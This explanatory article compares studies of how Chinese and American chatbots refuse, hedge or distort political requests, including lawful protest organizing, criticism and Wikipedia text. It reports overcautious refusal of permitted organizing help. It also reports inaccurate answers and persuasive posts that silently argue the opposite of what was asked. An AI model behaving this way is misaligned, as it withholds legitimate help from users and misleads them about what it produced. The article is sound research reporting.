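The researchers included 12 requests with no political content, such as a charity book drive for a library, to check whether the models were more likely to refuse any request that involved organizing. Organizing raised refusals by only 8 percentage points for these requests, compared with 27 points for the political ones. Twelve requests and four models are too few to be conclusive, and the difference was not statistically significant in one of the researchers' two tests.

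The average also hides large differences between the four Chinese-developed models, so the theory describes some of them much better than others. Organizing raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but it made almost no difference for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's refusals depended instead on the country. It refused 90.3% of requests set in China and 11.1% of those set abroad.

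It also fails to predict how often the models would refuse plain criticism. They refused 42% of the requests in which one person wanted to criticize the government without organizing anyone. Confusing criticism with organizing doesn't explain these refusals, because DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labeled 95.2% of the solo political requests as not organizing anyone when asked to label the requests instead of carrying them out. Doubao refused even to apply a label in 61 of 72 attempts involving political organizing in China.

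A human censor can leave useful criticism online and pass it to officials, but a chatbot company gains nothing from such criticism. This gives the company another reason to refuse too much, in addition to its legal ones.

### The American models had a gap too

The American models refused an average of 22.9% of requests set in China. Nearly all of their refusals involved organizing, and the published percentages imply that they refused about 45% of requests to organize something in China. They refused almost none of the solo requests about China and none of the requests set in foreign democracies. An exile in Toronto who wants to help relatives hold a lawful petition drive in Chengdu could therefore have trouble getting help from an American model as well as a Chinese one.

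Organizing raised the American models' refusals by about 7 points when the user supported the government and 22 points when the user opposed it. For the Chinese-developed models, the increase was slightly larger for supporters. The American pattern looks more like caution about helping dissidents in a dangerous place than a censor's fear of crowds, though both could contribute.

Liu and colleagues also ran a broader comparison, which found no clear difference between the two countries' models. It used 58 harmful political requests, such as for help rigging elections or suppressing opponents, and 58 other harmful requests. The Chinese-developed models refused more of both, and the difference was 18.4 points larger for the political ones. However, randomly reassigning the eight models to two groups would produce a result at least that large about 24% of the time. Without GPT-4o and Gemini,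 the difference disappeared. A higher refusal rate would not have been evidence of censorship, because refusing these requests was the right response.

The minimal pairs are better evidence because they compare each model with itself. They show that changing the country changes the answer, but not why.

### Language, location and time

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese on the four Chinese-developed models. The effect of organizing was about the same, at 29 points, but the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to 18.

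Part of that drop is misleading, because the models more often gave heavily hedged answers that left out some of the help. These answers, which the researchers call deflection, made up 23% of the responses to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. Replies that only pointed to official channels were already counted as refusals. When the researchers also counted the hedged answers as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rose to 32 points.

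The Board tested from one location, but for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues used VPNs in 12 countries to send models sensitive questions and statements. They collected more than 700,000 responses from 15 models in 13 languages. On average, location had a small effect. The models refused or evaded 33.0% of the prompts sent from Russia, the highest rate of any country, compared with 29.8% overall.

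Some combinations varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded over 50% of a set of prompts about German politics when they came from India, compared with about 35% from Germany and 29% from Brazil. The researchers did not repeat each prompt several times, so some of this variation could be chance. They also ran models on their own computers and told them where the user was, which made no significant difference. This suggests that any effect of location comes from the companies' online services rather than from the models.

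On average, language had a larger effect than location. The models refused or evaded 33.8% of prompts in Zulu and 22.4% in Portuguese. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that the models saw little Zulu text in training and became overcautious. If so, speakers of less common languages may get worse help with political requests even where the law is permissive.

A model's behavior can also change from one month to the next. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman, which asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages every two weeks. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated. OpenAI had not announced either change.

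Dai and colleagues note that the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills were in the news at the time, but say they can only speculate about a connection. They also show that a single attempt can mislead. GPT-4.1 had never refused a page about anti-abortion movements in the regular checks, but when the researchers repeated the request 100 times, it refused 75 times. An organizer who is refused a flyer might therefore get one by asking again later, even if the policy hasn't changed.

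### Training data, safety training or deliberate rules

Three explanations could account for the gaps between countries. The models may have absorbed a government's views from censored text. Safety training may have taught them to associate certain places with danger. Or a company may have built in a rule. None of the studies had access to the companies' internal information, so they have to infer the cause from the models' behavior.

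*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, by Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, tested the first explanation on seven American models. Mainland China writes Chinese in Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones, so the researchers could ask the same question in Chinese and change only the script. If censored text influences a model, that influence should be stronger in its answers to the Simplified version.

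The models' answers differed depending on whether the prompt used Simplified or Traditional Chinese characters. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned some tension with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described mass detention and accused the Chinese government of genocide. Answers in Simplified characters also tended to be more neutral. Every model showed signs of this bias on at least one measure. The tests used a set of ordinary nouns as a control.

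Across the seven models, Ahmed and colleagues counted more refusals to questions in Traditional characters (9,835) than in Simplified ones (7,850). Many of the questions were about sex rather than politics, so these totals are weak evidence about protest requests. Even so, they suggest that censored training text affects how a model describes events more than whether it answers.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question up to 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese-developed models refused about 10% to 60% of the time, while no foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as the training-data explanation predicts, but this difference was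 much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign developers.

Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. Most of the gap disappeared on these, so weaker technology or different customers at the Chinese companies probably don't explain it. The Chinese-developed model with the lowest refusal rate, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. That timing suggests the rules mattered, but ChatGLM also came from an academic background, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved a cause.

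The evidence of deliberate filtering is more direct in the Chinese services. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek often returned an error reading "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, and Liu and colleagues encountered a similar block from Qwen. To produce such errors, someone has to build a filter and decide what it should catch.

Filters probably don't explain everything, because some of the restriction remains when people download the models. Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek's online service refused or evaded 41.4% of prompts about religion in China, while the version they ran on their own computers did so for about 24%. For the Chinese-developed models, deliberate rules applied through both filters and training probably explain much of the gap.

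The evidence suggests that safety training better explains how the American models behaved. A written rule against criticizing politicians would have stopped the flyers about Trump, and a rule based on local law would have stopped those about Erdoğan. Training data alone doesn't explain the results well either. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same text, but one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions and the other refused none.

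Safety training could produce this uneven pattern without anyone intending it. A model trained to be careful about danger to users, and trained on many accurate reports of arrests in China, may treat a petition in Chengdu as a hazard. Mentions of Taiwan could trigger the same reaction because Taiwan so often appears in text about conflict with China. This explanation fits the results but is a guess. A company could also have deliberately chosen to protect users this way. The developers could check by searching their training examples for such refusals, which outsiders cannot do.

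The Board similarly suggests that weak associations from training data may explain some of the differences between countries, and that later training more likely explains the consistent ones. A model's willingness to give opinions looks like a company's choice, since most models either answered or declined regardless of the country. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and xAI says it aims to maximize users' control.

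### What refusal rates leave out

The percentages in these studies can't go into a single ranking, because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Counted as a refusal | Counted separately or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Declining, or writing a flyer that was neutral or praised the target | A feeble flyer with some criticism in it |
| Liu and colleagues | Declining, or only pointing to official channels | Hedged answers that gave part of the help |
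| Pan and Xu | A short reply containing a phrase such as "I cannot" | Answers that were evasive or false |
| Dai and colleagues | Error messages and explicit refusals | Text that the model quietly altered |
| Lipphardt and colleagues | Declining outright | Evasion, partial answers and some disagreement with hateful statements |

False answers can do more harm than refusals, because users may believe them. Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models they scored. One Chinese-developed model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

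A model can agree to write a persuasive post but argue the opposite of the position requested. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro tested this for The Future of Free Speech (2025) by asking GPT and DeepSeek models for social media posts on 19 issues. The models refused none of the requests. When asked to answer a question in the negative, both models argued for the affirmative 22% of the time. When asked to argue for the affirmative, GPT argued for the negative 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%.

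Some of these reversals may be simple mistakes, since it is easy to misread what "no" means as an answer to a complicated question, but the pattern across topics suggests that mistakes don't explain all of them. GPT resisted arguing against free speech, and DeepSeek resisted claiming that China was destabilizing the Middle East. An organizer would notice a flyer that praised the health minister, but might miss one reversed post among fifty that an agent had published.

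A refusal rate also doesn't measure how easily users can get around a model's refusals by rewording a request. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around this way.

All of these results describe older models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations than any tested here. The Board's "Claude Sonnet 4" was version 4.5, from September 2025, and most of the models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023. Refusals fell between some earlier models. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused 1.2% of their Wikipedia pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025) also found that refusals to write controversial content had fallen since 2024. Among eight chatbots, it ranked Grok 4 as the most open and the models from Alibaba and DeepSeek as the most restrictive.

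Fewer refusals overall don't necessarily mean a smaller gap between countries. Liu and colleagues tested some newer American models than the Board did, and the American models as a group still refused far more requests about China than about anywhere else. They didn't report separate results for each American model, so it isn't clear whether the newest ones did better than GPT-4o, the oldest.

The tests also cover only part of what an organizer might ask. The Board requested a simple flyer, and Liu and colleagues specified that every activity was lawful. None of the tests included requests for a plan for marshals on a march the police had banned, settings for a VPN, or advice on keeping a phone from recording who attended. The researchers also did not check whether the help would have worked. A persuasive flyer for the restrictive capital would have counted as a success even if it exposed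 the organizer by including their phone number.
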